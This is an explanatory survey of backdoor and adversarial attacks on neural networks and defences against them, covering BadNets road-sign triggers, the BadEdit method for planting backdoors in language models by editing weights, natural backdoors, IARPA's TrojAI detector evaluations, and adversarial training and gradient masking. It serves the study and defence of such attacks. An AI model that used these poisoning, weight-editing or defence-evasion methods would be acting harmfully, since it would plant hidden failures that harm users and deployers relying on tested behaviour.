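# Defenses against adversarial attacks on neural networks, and how they are tested against backdoors

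## Attacks during training and attacks at inference

An adversarial attack on a neural network is a deliberate attempt to make the network err, often in a way that serves the attacker. Because neural networks learn their behavior from examples, an attacker can interfere at two stages. During training, the attacker can tamper with the examples or the network's parameters. At inference, when the trained network processes new inputs, the attacker can alter those inputs. A backdoor attack combines the two by planting a hidden behavior during training and later activating it with a trigger, such as a sticker on a road sign or an odd phrase in a text. Until the trigger appears, the network can perform as well as one without a backdoor. Ordinary accuracy tests therefore miss the backdoor, and researchers have had to develop separate methods to find it.

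*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST AI 100-2), classifies these attacks. It also covers privacy attacks, which extract information about the training data or the model and are a separate subject.

### Classifiers, training and latent representations

Most work on backdoors concerns classifiers, networks that assign each input to one of a fixed set of classes. For example, a network that names road signs takes a photograph as a list of pixel values, x, and returns a list of probabilities, one per class. Its answer is the class with the highest probability. The network is a function F(x; Θ), where Θ is the set of its adjustable parameters, often many millions of them.

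Training means choosing Θ. The developer collects N examples (xᵢ, yᵢ), each an input with its label, and picks a loss function L, which is small when a prediction is close to the label and large when it is far off. The training algorithm then looks for the parameters with the smallest total loss:

Θ* = arg min over Θ of Σᵢ L(F(xᵢ; Θ), yᵢ)

Nobody can compute the exact minimum of the loss for a large network, so the algorithm takes many small steps, each changing the parameters in a direction that lowers the loss. The formula doesn't include why a label is correct, so the network can learn any regularity in the examples that lowers the loss, and backdoor attackers rely on this.

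The network computes its answer in layers. Each layer multiplies the previous layer's output by a matrix of weights, adds a constant vector and applies a simple nonlinear function. The resulting numbers are the layer's activations. An input's latent representation is the vector of activations that the network computes for it before the final output. Inputs that the network treats alike tend to have similar latent representations, so defenders often search these representations for traces of an attack that they cannot see in the pixels.

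### What a threat model contains

A claim that a defense works means little without a threat model, which states the attacker's goal, knowledge and capabilities, and the stage at which the attacker acts.

Vassilev and colleagues distinguish attacks by their goals. An availability breakdown makes a system useless to everyone, while an integrity violation makes it produce the particular wrong answers the attacker wants. They also sort attackers into three grades by knowledge. A white-box attacker knows the training data, the architecture and the training settings. A black-box attacker knows almost nothing and may only be able to send queries and read the replies. A gray-box attacker falls in between and might, for example, know the architecture but not the parameters. White-box assumptions are often unrealistic, but they test a defense against the worst case. The taxonomy counts adaptive attacks,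 in which the attacker knows the defense in use, as white-box.

An attacker's capabilities are separate from its knowledge. An attacker may control some of the training data, the model's parameters, the source code of the training program or the inputs at inference. An attacker who controls training data may not control the labels. For instance, someone who uploads files to a malware-analysis service chooses the files, but antivirus software assigns the labels.

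The threat model should also cover the defender's access, which researchers describe less carefully. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025), a review of how researchers evaluate backdoor defenses, applies the same three grades to the defender. Someone who downloads a model from a public repository and fine-tunes it (trains it further on their own data) may have full access to the parameters. Someone who rents a model through an online interface sees only inputs and outputs. In all these cases, researchers usually assume that the defender has a set of clean examples the attacker has not touched. This is a strong assumption, and many defenses would not run without those examples.

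### From evasion to backdoor poisoning

An evasion attack alters an input at inference without changing the network. The altered input is called an adversarial example, and the change is often too slight for a person to notice. With white-box access, the attacker can calculate which pixel changes will alter the network's output. Query access is often enough, and Vassilev and colleagues report that recent black-box attacks typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. Attackers outside the laboratory may use simpler methods. In a case described in the NIST taxonomy, Apruzzese and colleagues examined 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing-page detector had marked as uncertain. They found 100 adversarial examples, which attackers had made using techniques such as cropping, masking and blurring.

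Poisoning attacks happen earlier, during training. Vassilev and colleagues drew this branch of their taxonomy from the framework in *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers. The least targeted kind, availability poisoning, degrades the model's performance on inputs in general. In 2008, Nelson and colleagues did this to a spam filter by adding "spam" messages to its training data that contained long runs of words from legitimate mail. The filter then began to block legitimate mail. Developers who monitor standard performance metrics will usually notice such an attack because it lowers them.

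Targeted poisoning is harder to notice because it changes the model's answer on only a few chosen inputs. An attacker who controls the labels can easily teach the model this mistake by adding several training examples that resemble the chosen input but have the wrong label. Researchers have therefore concentrated on the clean-label version, in which the altered examples keep their correct labels. The attacker doesn't need to alter the chosen input at inference.

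In backdoor poisoning, the attacker targets all inputs that carry a trigger, and can create these inputs when needed and in any number. According to the NIST taxonomy, backdoor attacks are the only attacks in the literature that require control of both the training data and the data at inference. However, the taxonomy also covers backdoors planted without control of the training data, by changing the source code or editing the model's parameters directly. Editing the parameters directly is called model poisoning, and it leaves no poisoned examples to find.

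### The backdoor attack, formally

Abad and colleagues give the standard formulation of a backdoor attack. The training set D consists of N pairs (x, y). The attacker chooses M of them, with M much smaller than N, and the ratio ε = M/N is the poison rate. A function φ inserts the trigger t into each chosen input x, producing φ(x, t). The trigger may be the same for every input or vary between inputs. In a dirty-label attack, the usual kind, the attacker also replaces the label y with the target class ŷ. The poisoned pairs (φ(x, t), ŷ) replace the originals, and the developer unknowingly trains on the mixture.

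Splitting the total loss into two sums makes the effect visible:

Σ over the N − M clean pairs of L(F(x; Θ), y) + Σ over the M poisoned pairs of L(F(φ(x, t); Θ), ŷ)

A network with enough parameters can make both sums small at once by learning the ordinary task from the clean pairs and learning from the poisoned pairs to predict the target class whenever the trigger is present. A test set without triggers measures only how well the network learned the ordinary task.

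A clean-label attacker who wants a network to associate a sticker with the label "speed limit" can put the sticker only on pictures that already show speed-limit signs. The network could classify those pictures correctly without using the sticker. For this reason, clean-label attacks typically need more poisoned examples, as Vassilev and colleagues note, though they also regard this kind of attacker as more realistic.

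### BadNets

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) introduced the first backdoor poisoning attack on neural networks in *BadNets*. In their threat model, a user without enough computing power hires an outside trainer, sends them a network design and a training set, and receives the trained parameters. The user does not fully trust the trainer, so they accept the network only if its accuracy on held-out examples reaches a set level. The trainer can do anything during training except change the network's design, so the same weights must both detect the trigger and perform the intended task.

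Gu and colleagues' first experiment used MNIST, a standard set of small grayscale images of handwritten digits. The trigger was a single bright pixel, or a small pattern of them, in the bottom right corner, where the ordinary images are always dark. They copied a random portion of the training images, added the trigger to the copies, relabeled them and added them to the training set. (The formal statement replaces examples instead of adding them, so here M copies make up M/(N + M) of the final set.) In one version of the attack, the network was meant to classify each digit with the trigger as the next digit up. The backdoored network misclassified 0.48% of clean images, compared with 0.50% for a network trained without the backdoor. It gave the attacker's chosen label for more than 99% of images with the trigger. The attack still succeeded when triggered images made up 10% of the training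 set.

Gu and colleagues ran a more serious test on road signs. The network had to find signs in photographs and classify them as stop signs, speed-limit signs or warning signs. The attacker wanted it to classify stop signs with a sticker on them as speed-limit signs. They tried three stickers as triggers, each about the size of a Post-it note.

| Trigger | Accuracy on clean images | Triggered stop signs read as speed limits |
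|---|---|---|
| None (honest network) | 90.0% | not applicable |
| Yellow square | 89.3% | 90.3% |
| Picture of a bomb | 87.1% | 94.2% |
| Picture of a flower | 90.2% | 93.7% |

They also stuck a real yellow Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network classified the sign as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence, though this result comes from a single photograph.

The averages make the attack look somewhat harder to detect than it was. With the bomb trigger, accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%, and a user who checked each class separately might well have rejected that network. The network with the flower trigger would have been harder to fault, since it lost 3.6 points on speed-limit signs and improved slightly on the other two classes.

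Gu and colleagues then tested whether the backdoor would survive if an unsuspecting user adapted the network to Swedish signs by keeping the early layers and retraining the last three on clean Swedish images. After this retraining, a network without the backdoor scored 72.7% on clean signs and 70.2% on signs with the sticker, while the backdoored network scored 74.9% and 61.6%. The backdoor had survived in a weaker form that lowered accuracy on signs with the sticker. In the original network, the researchers had found three groups of neurons that became active only when the sticker was present. When they multiplied the input weights of those neurons by 20, accuracy on Swedish signs fell to 45.1% with the sticker and 68.3% without it. The neurons were also useful to defenders, because a backdoor that occupies its own part of the network might be possible to find.

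Few attackers have as much power as a malicious trainer. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (2017) defines a weaker attacker, who adds a few poisoned examples to the training set without directly accessing the learning system. Anyone whose pictures end up in a public dataset could do this.

### Measuring attacks and detectors

An attacker needs a backdoored model to have both high clean accuracy and a high attack success rate (ASR). Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary, trigger-free inputs that the model classifies correctly. ASR is the share of triggered inputs on which the model behaves as the attacker intends.

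Two rates measure how well a detector tells backdoored models from clean ones. The true positive rate is the share of backdoored models it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of clean models it flags by mistake.

| Items tested | Number | Outcome counted | Count | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images, one backdoored classifier | 1,000 | Correct class | 940 | Clean accuracy 94% |
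| Triggered images, same classifier | 500 | Target class | 480 | ASR 96% |
| Backdoored models, one detector | 50 | Flagged | 40 | True positive rate 80% |
| Clean models, same detector | 50 | Flagged | 5 | False positive rate 10% |
| Pairs of one backdoored and one clean model | 2,500 | Backdoored model scores higher | 2,250 | ROC-AUC 0.90 |

The 500 triggered images should all come from classes other than the target. If the target class is speed-limit signs, a correctly classified speed-limit sign is not evidence of a backdoor, because a clean network would give the same result.

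Most detectors return a score, and the user decides how high it must be to count as an alarm. A lower threshold catches more backdoored models but also flags more clean ones. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold changes, and ROC-AUC, in the last row, is the area under that curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen backdoored model scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, with ties counted as half. Fifty models of each kind make 2,500 pairs, and the detector ranks 2,250 of them correctly, so its ROC-AUC is 0.90. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect detector would give 1.0. Because ROC-AUC covers every threshold, two detectors with the same 0.90 can differ widely at the threshold a user chooses. The same three measures apply to a filter that looks for triggered inputs, with inputs in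 place of models.

### Where a defender can act

A defender can search the training data for poisoned examples before training, or change the training procedure so that a few bad examples have less influence. After training, the defender can inspect the model and perhaps repair it. At inference, the defender can examine each input and reject suspicious ones, usually with little time to decide.

The threat model determines which of these options are available. Abad and colleagues analyzed 183 papers on backdoor defenses and found that nearly 60% of the defenses act after training and 33% during it, while very few clean the data beforehand. They think this emphasis neglects the stages where a defense would be more effective. The criticism is fair for a company that trains its own models on data from the internet, but it doesn't apply to the user in the BadNets scenario, who receives the parameters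 from a stranger and can work only with the finished model and its live inputs.

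## What a backdoor is, and what only looks like one

Gu and colleagues knew their road-sign network had a backdoor because they had put it there. Someone who downloads a model can examine only its behavior and weights, and several accidental defects look much like backdoors. The number of backdoors a detector finds therefore depends on how "backdoor" is defined.

Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, define a backdoor purely by behavior. A model has one if somebody can find a transformation g of its inputs, the trigger, that meets four conditions:

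1. The model classifies ordinary inputs accurately.
2. It assigns the transformed inputs g(x) to a target class.
3. The same g works on most inputs, either from every class or from one chosen source class.
4. A person would still put g(x) in the same class as x.

The trigger may be visible, since a person still recognizes a stop sign with a sticker on it. Nobody can compute how a person would label every image, so in practice Tao and colleagues substitute a distance limit, Φ(h(g(x)), h(x)) ≤ β. The function h describes the image (by its pixels or overall style, for example), Φ measures how much the trigger changes that description, and β is the largest change allowed.

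Most of the literature also requires that someone planted the behavior. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines a backdoor as an association that an adversary implants. A trigger-like weakness in a model that nobody tampered with is instead a natural backdoor. *The IC is Reigning-in Trojan AI Intruders* (2024), from IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, adds two practical requirements. The adversary must be able to control the trigger, and the trigger must be rare in normal use, or users will see the model misbehave.

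### Kinds of trigger

The simplest trigger is a fixed patch. Tao and colleagues write it as

x′ = (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ δ

where δ is the pattern, m is a mask with values from 0 to 1, and ⊙ means multiplying pixel by pixel. Where m is 0 the original pixel stays, where m is 1 the pattern replaces it, and values in between blend the two. In a sample-specific attack, m and δ are functions of x. The attacker typically trains a second network to draw a different pattern for each image, so the triggered images share a rule but no visible mark.

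Whole-image triggers change the entire picture rather than adding a patch. The attacker may warp the picture slightly or apply a color filter like those on Instagram. A semantic trigger is an ordinary object or attribute, which the attacker can add in the physical world. In IARPA's example, a classifier that distinguishes soldiers from civilians labels anyone wearing a certain military patch as a civilian.

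An attacker can also restrict when a trigger works. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of IARPA's TrojAI program for testing backdoor detectors, describes three such restrictions. A class-conditional trigger works on only one source class, so testing it on the wrong class would miss a working backdoor. A location-dependent trigger works only in a certain part of the image, and a color-dependent trigger works only in a certain color, such as red. To train a class-conditional trigger, the program's staff also put the patch on images of other classes and left those labels correct, so the network had to learn the combination of patch and class. Some models had up to four triggers with different sources and targets.

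An attack is "clean-label" if the poisoned training examples keep their correct labels, regardless of what the trigger looks like. For one set of models that classify network traffic, TrojAI staff added triggers to harmless examples and kept the label "harmless".

### Routes into the model

Attackers can insert a backdoor by editing a model's weights as well as by poisoning its training data. Reese and colleagues describe one such editing method for language models, BadEdit, by Li and colleagues. It treats certain layers as a lookup table. The attacker records the internal activations that the trigger produces (the key), calculates the vector that would lead to the desired output (the value), and solves for the weight change that links them. Li and colleagues needed 15 clean examples and their poisoned counterparts. They often reached an attack success rate near 100% on models with 1.5 and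 6 billion parameters, with a negligible loss of ordinary performance.

Weights can also change after delivery. Abbasi and colleagues describe an attack by Dong and colleagues in which the model appears benign until a single bit flips in the memory of the machine running it, so an inspection before deployment would examine a model whose backdoor does not work yet. An attacker may instead hide the behavior in the network's architecture, the layout of its layers. TrojAI excluded these attacks because a buyer can compare the layout with published designs.

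The way a backdoor is inserted affects which other triggers the model ends up with. According to *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2021), earlier researchers had found that poisoning creates several working triggers besides the intended one. Sun and Agarwal (2020), in *Poisoned classifiers are not only backdoored, they are fundamentally broken*, generated such triggers without the original trigger or the training data, so anyone with a copy of an ordinary poisoned classifier can exploit it. The definition of a backdoor therefore can't require that only the attacker can use it, even though some cryptographic backdoors do require a secret key.

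### The lookalikes

Several other failures share some of a backdoor's properties.

| Failure | Tampering in training? | Does one change work on many inputs? | Usual result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial example | No | No, the attacker computes it for one input | A wrong class, chosen or not |
| Universal perturbation | No | Yes, a faint change across the whole input | Any wrong class |
| Adversarial patch | No | Yes, a visible local pattern | Often a chosen class |
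| Ordinary error | No | No change needed | A wrong class |
| Learned shortcut | No | Sometimes | The class that the cue accompanied in training |
| Backdoor | Yes | Yes | The target class |

An adversarial patch and a patch backdoor may differ only in that the backdoor was planted by tampering before the defender received the model. Reese and colleagues acknowledge that when a detector finds a patch that causes strong misclassification, it may have found either one. Three cases show how much depends on that column.

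Tao and colleagues downloaded VGG16, a standard image classifier trained normally on the ImageNet photograph collection, and searched for a patch that would act as a trigger. They found one of about 22 × 22 pixels, or 0.9% of the image, that made the network assign 93.82% of the 50,000 validation images to a single class. A planted patch used for comparison covered 4.6% of the image. The network has a natural backdoor, meaning that it meets all four behavioral conditions although nobody planted anything.

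Tao and colleagues found natural backdoors in all 56 normally trained models they examined, 315 in total, while existing scanners for planted backdoors found at most 65. In a text classifier, adding the word "tomatoes" changed the predicted label for 90% of the film reviews they tested. A stricter β, the limit on how large a change they allowed, would have lowered the count of 315.

Reese and colleagues mention models that learn to associate cows with grassy backgrounds. To test whether this is a natural backdoor, one could put photographs of dogs on a grass background, where a person would still see a dog. If the model calls most of them cows and still does well on ordinary photographs, it meets the behavioral definition. If it calls only a few of them cows, it has a shortcut that reduces its accuracy somewhat. Grass is also too common to suit IARPA's stealthy adversary, because the model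 would often fail without an attack. A rarer cue would work better. In another of Reese and colleagues' examples, a classifier of aerial photographs associates soccer fields with schools, and an adversary builds a soccer field on a military base.

Suppose every red car in a training set is labeled "truck", either because a saboteur mislabeled them or because a careless annotator misread the instructions. The files are identical in both cases, and two training runs with the same settings and random numbers would produce identical weights, so no examination of the data or the model could show which happened. The result is a semantic backdoor, made without editing any pixels, if a saboteur was responsible, and a labeling error with the same consequences if the annotator was. An independent test set with enough red cars would expose the fault, but in a test set labeled by the same annotator,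 the model's "truck" answers would be scored as correct.

### Natural backdoors in the TrojAI program

False positives were a problem throughout TrojAI. Reese and colleagues report that many occurred because detectors reacted to a model's ordinary errors, and that the teams had to build filters against them. The staff tried to keep clean and backdoored models distinguishable by making both accurate and reasonably robust to adversarial examples.

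They also asked whether natural backdoors caused some of the false positives. For each clean model in the first 12 rounds, they counted how many teams' best detectors classified it correctly. If no more than half did, they considered the model a candidate for having a natural backdoor. They found 126 candidates among 1,730 clean models, about 7%, and the share ranged from 1% to 14% across rounds. This procedure can't show that natural backdoors cause false positives, because it picks the candidates by their false positives.

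The staff then compared the candidates' training settings with those of 10,000 random groups of clean models. In Round 5, which used text classifiers, half of the 36 candidates were trained on grocery reviews, one of 11 source datasets. Candidates also tended to have had stronger adversarial training, which means training a network on adversarial examples to make it robust. This was awkward because the staff had wanted robustness to make clean and backdoored models easier to tell apart. Neither pattern held in every round, and the analysis did not establish a cause.

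A more direct test used the traffic-sign classifiers of Round 11. The staff optimized patches against clean and backdoored models, five times per model, in three sizes and two positions. Large patches in the background worked on nearly all models, probably because the network classified the patch as if it were the main sign. Small patches on the sign itself, covering 5–15% of it, most closely matched TrojAI's planted triggers. On some backdoored models these small patches reached an ASR above 80%, and in many cases the optimization had recovered the planted trigger. When the attack started from the planted trigger's source class, 73% of these strong patches made the model predict the planted target class.

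Apart from the rediscovered triggers, clean and backdoored models looked alike, and no small patch on a sign worked more than 80% of the time, while the planted triggers nearly always worked. Reese and colleagues concluded that natural backdoors did not appear to have distorted the program's scores.

That conclusion is reasonable for Round 11 but hard to extend to other rounds. Only one of Round 11's 108 clean models was a candidate, so the staff had almost no shared false alarms to study. They left the correlation between natural backdoors and false positives for future work. Evidence from earlier rounds points the other way. *EX-RAY* (2021), a method for separating planted triggers from natural features, used models from Rounds 2 to 4 and a scanner called ABS that searches for triggers up to a set size. A high size limit let ABS catch large planted triggers, but it also made ABS find many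 natural ones, which led to false positives.

### The argument that triggers are just features

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, argue that the trouble in separating the two is fundamental. Their target is the common view of poisoned examples as outliers that a statistical filter could remove. The argument runs as follows:

1. A trigger is a feature of the data, like ears or grass. Formally, a feature is any function φ that returns 1 for inputs that have it and 0 for the rest.
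2. Clean datasets contain features that work like triggers, and an attacker can build a trigger that looks like a natural feature.
3. Telling planted features from natural ones requires knowledge of what the clean data look like, and nobody has a formal description of natural images.
4. So without an assumption about the data or the attack, no method can detect backdoors in general.

If a dataset, such as the one with the mislabeled cars, could have arisen with or without an attacker, any procedure that uses only the dataset must return the same answer in both cases.

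The definition of a feature in the first premise is so broad that it excludes almost nothing. Even a sample-specific trigger counts, because some function picks out the altered images. Khaddaj and colleagues note that one would ideally limit φ to a class of valid features, and any such limit is an assumption. The premise also concerns training examples. An attacker who edits weights leaves no examples that carry the feature, so the argument as they frame it doesn't cover a defender who inspects a finished model.

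To support the second premise, they pasted computer-generated hats onto cat pictures in ImageNet without changing any labels. Models trained on the result were more likely to predict "cat" when a hat appeared. Tennis balls have a similar effect in the unmodified ImageNet, as do deer antlers in CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. These examples show that natural and planted features can overlap, but not that most attacks fall in the overlap. Someone who knows what the labels mean can distinguish antlers, which are evidence of a deer, from a yellow square, which isn't evidence of a speed limit. The gap in strength in TrojAI's Round 11 also counts against the premise, though Tao and colleagues' 93.82% patch shows that the gap can close.

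The third premise holds for a defender with no outside information, but most defenders have some. Many have a clean dataset from another source or know who produced the labels. In *What Do Deep Nets Learn?* (2021), patterns that worked as triggers on a normally trained network also worked on a backdoored one, but patterns from the backdoored network did not work on the normal one. A defender with a trustworthy model for the same task could use that difference. Trusting that model amounts to an assumption about clean data, so this approach is consistent with the conclusion of Khaddaj and colleagues. It makes their conclusion less discouraging, though, because some assumptions are easy to satisfy.

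### A detector for the strongest feature

Khaddaj and colleagues' own assumption is that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. To measure strength, let g_φ(k) be a model's average output on examples with feature φ when its training set contained exactly k other examples with that feature. (The output is the margin by which the model favors an example's label.) The strength is the gain from one more such example:

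s_φ(k) = g_φ(k + 1) − g_φ(k)

If p training examples carry the trigger and each model trains on a random fraction α of the data, the assumption is that

s_trigger(αp) ≥ s_φ(αp) + δ

for some δ > 0 and every other feature φ that also occurs in p examples. They justify it by the attack's success. With no poisoned examples, the trigger does nothing and g is small. With all p of them it works and g is large, so somewhere in between g must rise steeply. If some natural feature is stronger still, then it would make a better trigger, and in their view a defense has no reason to prefer the planted one.

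The detector first measures how training examples affect each other. Khaddaj and colleagues trained 100,000 small networks, each on a random half of CIFAR-10, and recorded the outputs. They used these to fit a linear model for each example, called a datamodel, which predicts the output on that example from which examples were in the training set. Poisoned examples should strongly raise the outputs on one another, so the detector searches for the group with the largest mutual effect. An exact search is infeasible, so it starts from a random group, swaps members as long as this increases the group's total effect, and repeats the process 1,000 times for each of several group sizes. Examples that often appear in the final groups get high scores. The defender removes the highest-scoring 10% of examples and trains a new model.

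The table gives the percentage accuracy on images with the trigger. A successful backdoor lowers this number. The last column shows results for Inverse Self-Paced Learning, an earlier defense by Jin and colleagues that assumes poisoned examples do not improve accuracy on clean ones.

| Attack | Poison rate | No defense | Strongest-feature detector | Inverse Self-Paced Learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
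| 1. Dirty-label | 1.5% | 19.90 | 85.06 | 86.15 |
| 2. Dirty-label | 5% | 12.92 | 83.13 | 85.82 |
| 3. Dirty-label | 1.5% | 49.57 | 84.11 | 85.57 |
| 4. Dirty-label | 5% | 10.67 | 83.72 | 85.18 |
| 5. Clean-label | 1.5% | 75.58 | 83.72 | 85.89 |
| 6. Clean-label | 5% | 41.89 | 84.79 | 86.11 |
| 7. Clean-label, simpler version | 5% | 71.68 | 84.02 | 82.31 |
| 8. Clean-label, simpler version | 10% | 52.08 | 84.66 | 71.27 |

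The detector stopped all eight attacks and lowered clean accuracy by roughly 1.5 to 3.5 points. The older defense did slightly better in six settings and much worse in the last one, so the new assumption's advantage is consistency. But the detector requires 100,000 training runs, and a defender who removes 10% of the data when 1.5% is poisoned discards mostly good examples.

The assumption failed in setting 2. Khaddaj and colleagues checked it by comparing the estimated strengths with the true list of poisoned examples, and the ROC-AUC was 0.609, compared with at least 0.97 in the other seven settings. Half of the dataset already contained enough poisoned examples to teach the model the backdoor, so one more made no difference and the measured strength was close to zero. Training on random 30% subsets instead raised the ROC-AUC to 0.993. But they found the problem by using the list of poisoned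 examples, which a real defender would not have. The justification only guarantees a steep rise somewhere between 0 and p, and the defender has to guess where. Trying several subset sizes would help, but each size would require another large batch of training runs.

### Does intent belong in the definition?

Tao and colleagues leave intent out of their definition of a backdoor. They compare backdoors to flaws in ordinary software, which count as vulnerabilities whether or not a programmer introduced them deliberately. This makes sense from the victim's point of view, since a natural trigger can do the same damage as a planted one. Reese and colleagues prefer the term "natural vulnerabilities", because "trojan" implies that someone meant to manipulate the model.

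If a backdoor doesn't have to be intentional, and all 56 ordinary models have at least one, a detector that always answers "yes" is always right but uninformative. It would be more useful to measure how small a trigger can be, how many inputs it works on and how easily an attacker could find it. TrojAI avoided this problem by counting a model as backdoored only if its staff had planted a trigger, which gave every model a definite answer. But a detector then lost points for flagging a model without a planted trigger, even if an attacker could use a patch against that model.

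If the definition requires intent, however, we can't tell whether the red cars example is a backdoor. Tampering is a better criterion because it concerns what someone did to the data or the weights, and it can leave records outside the model. A buyer deciding whether to deploy a classifier should care about any reliable trigger, planted or not, but needs those records, not just a detector's alarm, to decide whether to accuse the supplier.

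## Defenses against manipulated inputs at inference

A trigger reaches a model through its input, just as an adversarial example does. A defense against adversarial examples might therefore stop some backdoors too, although its designers usually assume that nobody tampered with the model. Most of these defenses protect only against small changes to the input, so whether they stop a trigger depends partly on how they measure the size of a change.

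The ℓ∞ and ℓ2 norms are common measures of how much an attacker changes an image. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, and the ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. If pixel values are scaled from 0 to 1, an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 lets the attacker alter every value in the image by up to 8 of the 255 brightness steps, which is hard to see. An ℓ2 limit allows either a few large changes or many small ones.

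### Adversarial training

Ordinary training lowers the loss on the examples as they are. Adversarial training lowers it on the worst versions of them that an attacker could make. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote this as a min-max problem:

min over Θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(F(x + δ; Θ), y) ]

Here δ is the attacker's change, S is the set of allowed changes (for example, those with an ℓ∞ norm of at most ε), and E is the average over examples. The inner maximization is an attack on the current network, and the outer minimization trains the network to withstand it. If training could bring the worst-case loss close to zero on every input, no allowed change would fool the network.

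Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network. Mądry and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent (PGD), which starts from a random point within the limit and repeats one step:

x ← Π( x + α · sign(∇ₓ L(F(x; Θ), y)) )

The gradient ∇ₓL shows, for each pixel value, which direction raises the loss. PGD moves every value by α in that direction, and the projection Π pulls back any value that has passed the limit. After a few steps, the training algorithm updates the weights as usual, using the altered image with its original label.

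PGD could miss a much worse change to the input elsewhere within the allowed limit. To check, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The runs ended in many different places, but with very similar losses and no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no gradient-based attack would do much better. The experiment doesn't rule out a rare point with much higher loss that gradient-based attacks fail to find.

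On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven PGD steps per training example and an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255. The resulting network classified 87.3% of clean images correctly, and 45.8% when a 20-step PGD attack altered them. The same architecture reached 95.2% on clean images after ordinary training, so training against PGD lowered clean accuracy by about eight points. It also takes longer. Each PGD step requires a forward and a backward pass through the network, so seven steps plus the weight update take roughly eight times as long as the update alone. The network must also be large, because it has to classify a whole region around each example correctly. When Mądry and colleagues trained small networks against PGD, some learned to give the same answer for every image.

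Training with a one-step attack takes much less computation, but the network may learn to resist only that attack. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) compared a one-step method with ten-step PGD training on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes. At the smallest of four attack limits, robust accuracy was 22.68% with the one-step method and 23.78% with the ten-step method. At the largest limit, the figures were 0% and 4.13%. On ImageNet, a network trained with the toolkit *EasyRobust* (2025) had robust accuracy 6 to 9 points higher than networks of the same architecture trained with two fast methods.

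### Robust accuracy on current benchmarks

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under attack. A weak attack inflates it, so researchers need a common test. Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020). It combines four attacks. Two are variants of projected gradient descent (PGD), the third looks for the smallest change that alters the model's answer, and the fourth queries the model without using gradients. An image counts as robust only if all four fail. When Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on published defenses, one of the PGD variants alone lowered the reported robust accuracy in 45 of 49 cases. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) still describes AutoAttack as widely considered the most reliable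 test.

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks models by their accuracy under AutoAttack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares all 186 of the leaderboard's adversarially trained models with ordinary ones. The table shows the most robust model in each category.

| Benchmark | Limit on the change | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy | Best ordinary model, clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 75.28% | 93.6% | 99.50% |
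| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 0.5 | 87.28% | 95.51% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 44.78% | 75.13% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 62.12% | 78.80% | 91.00% |

The best CIFAR-10 accuracy under attack at 8/255 has risen from 45.8% in 2017 to 75.28%, even though the test is now stronger. The leading model still gets about a quarter of the attacked images wrong. The newest model on RobustBench dates from 2024, so there may be better ones elsewhere. Researchers still use the collection, and *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) took 17 of its ImageNet classifiers from there.

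The last column of the table overstates how much adversarial training reduces clean accuracy, because the best ordinary models also differ in architecture and sometimes have more training data. When Bunzel matched architectures, the average loss under the ℓ∞ limits was 7.6 points on CIFAR-10, 17.5 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet. About half of the matches across all the benchmarks use a related architecture because nobody had published a figure for the exact one. With exact matches only, the average CIFAR-100 loss falls to 14.0 points, but this covers just ten models.

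Amini and colleagues built all four models in the table with the method from *MeanSparse* (2024), which takes an adversarially trained network and suppresses small variations of its activations around their average. This might only make PGD less effective without making the network more robust, so they also designed an adaptive attack that accounts for the suppression. The adaptive attack lowered accuracy more than ordinary PGD, but they report that a significant gain remained. They ran this test on a ResNet-18, a much smaller network than those at the top of the leaderboard.

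### Gradient masking

PGD works only if the gradient points toward a higher loss. If a defense rounds every pixel value to one of 16 levels before the network receives the image, a tiny change to a pixel usually doesn't change the rounded value, so the gradient is zero and PGD can't use it to choose a direction. A change that pushes some pixels over a rounding boundary may still fool the network. This is called gradient masking, because the defense makes the gradient useless for finding adversarial examples without removing them.

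In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) tested nine defenses from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. The defenses' designers had claimed robustness against white-box attackers but offered no proof. Seven of the defenses depended on masked gradients. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner defeated six of these completely and one partly, while staying within the attack limits each defense's designers had set. The other two defenses used adversarial training, and the claims made for them held up.

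The attacks were mostly simple once Athalye and colleagues had worked out why the gradient failed. If a defense includes an operation with no useful derivative, such as rounding, the attacker runs it normally but substitutes a smooth approximation when calculating the gradient. Often the attacker can leave the operation out of the gradient calculation, because its output is so close to its input. If the defense makes random choices, the gradient from a single run is misleading, so the attacker averages the gradients from many runs. If the defense runs a long chain of computations, gradients can vanish or explode, and the attacker can use the same kind of approximation or rewrite the problem in other variables.

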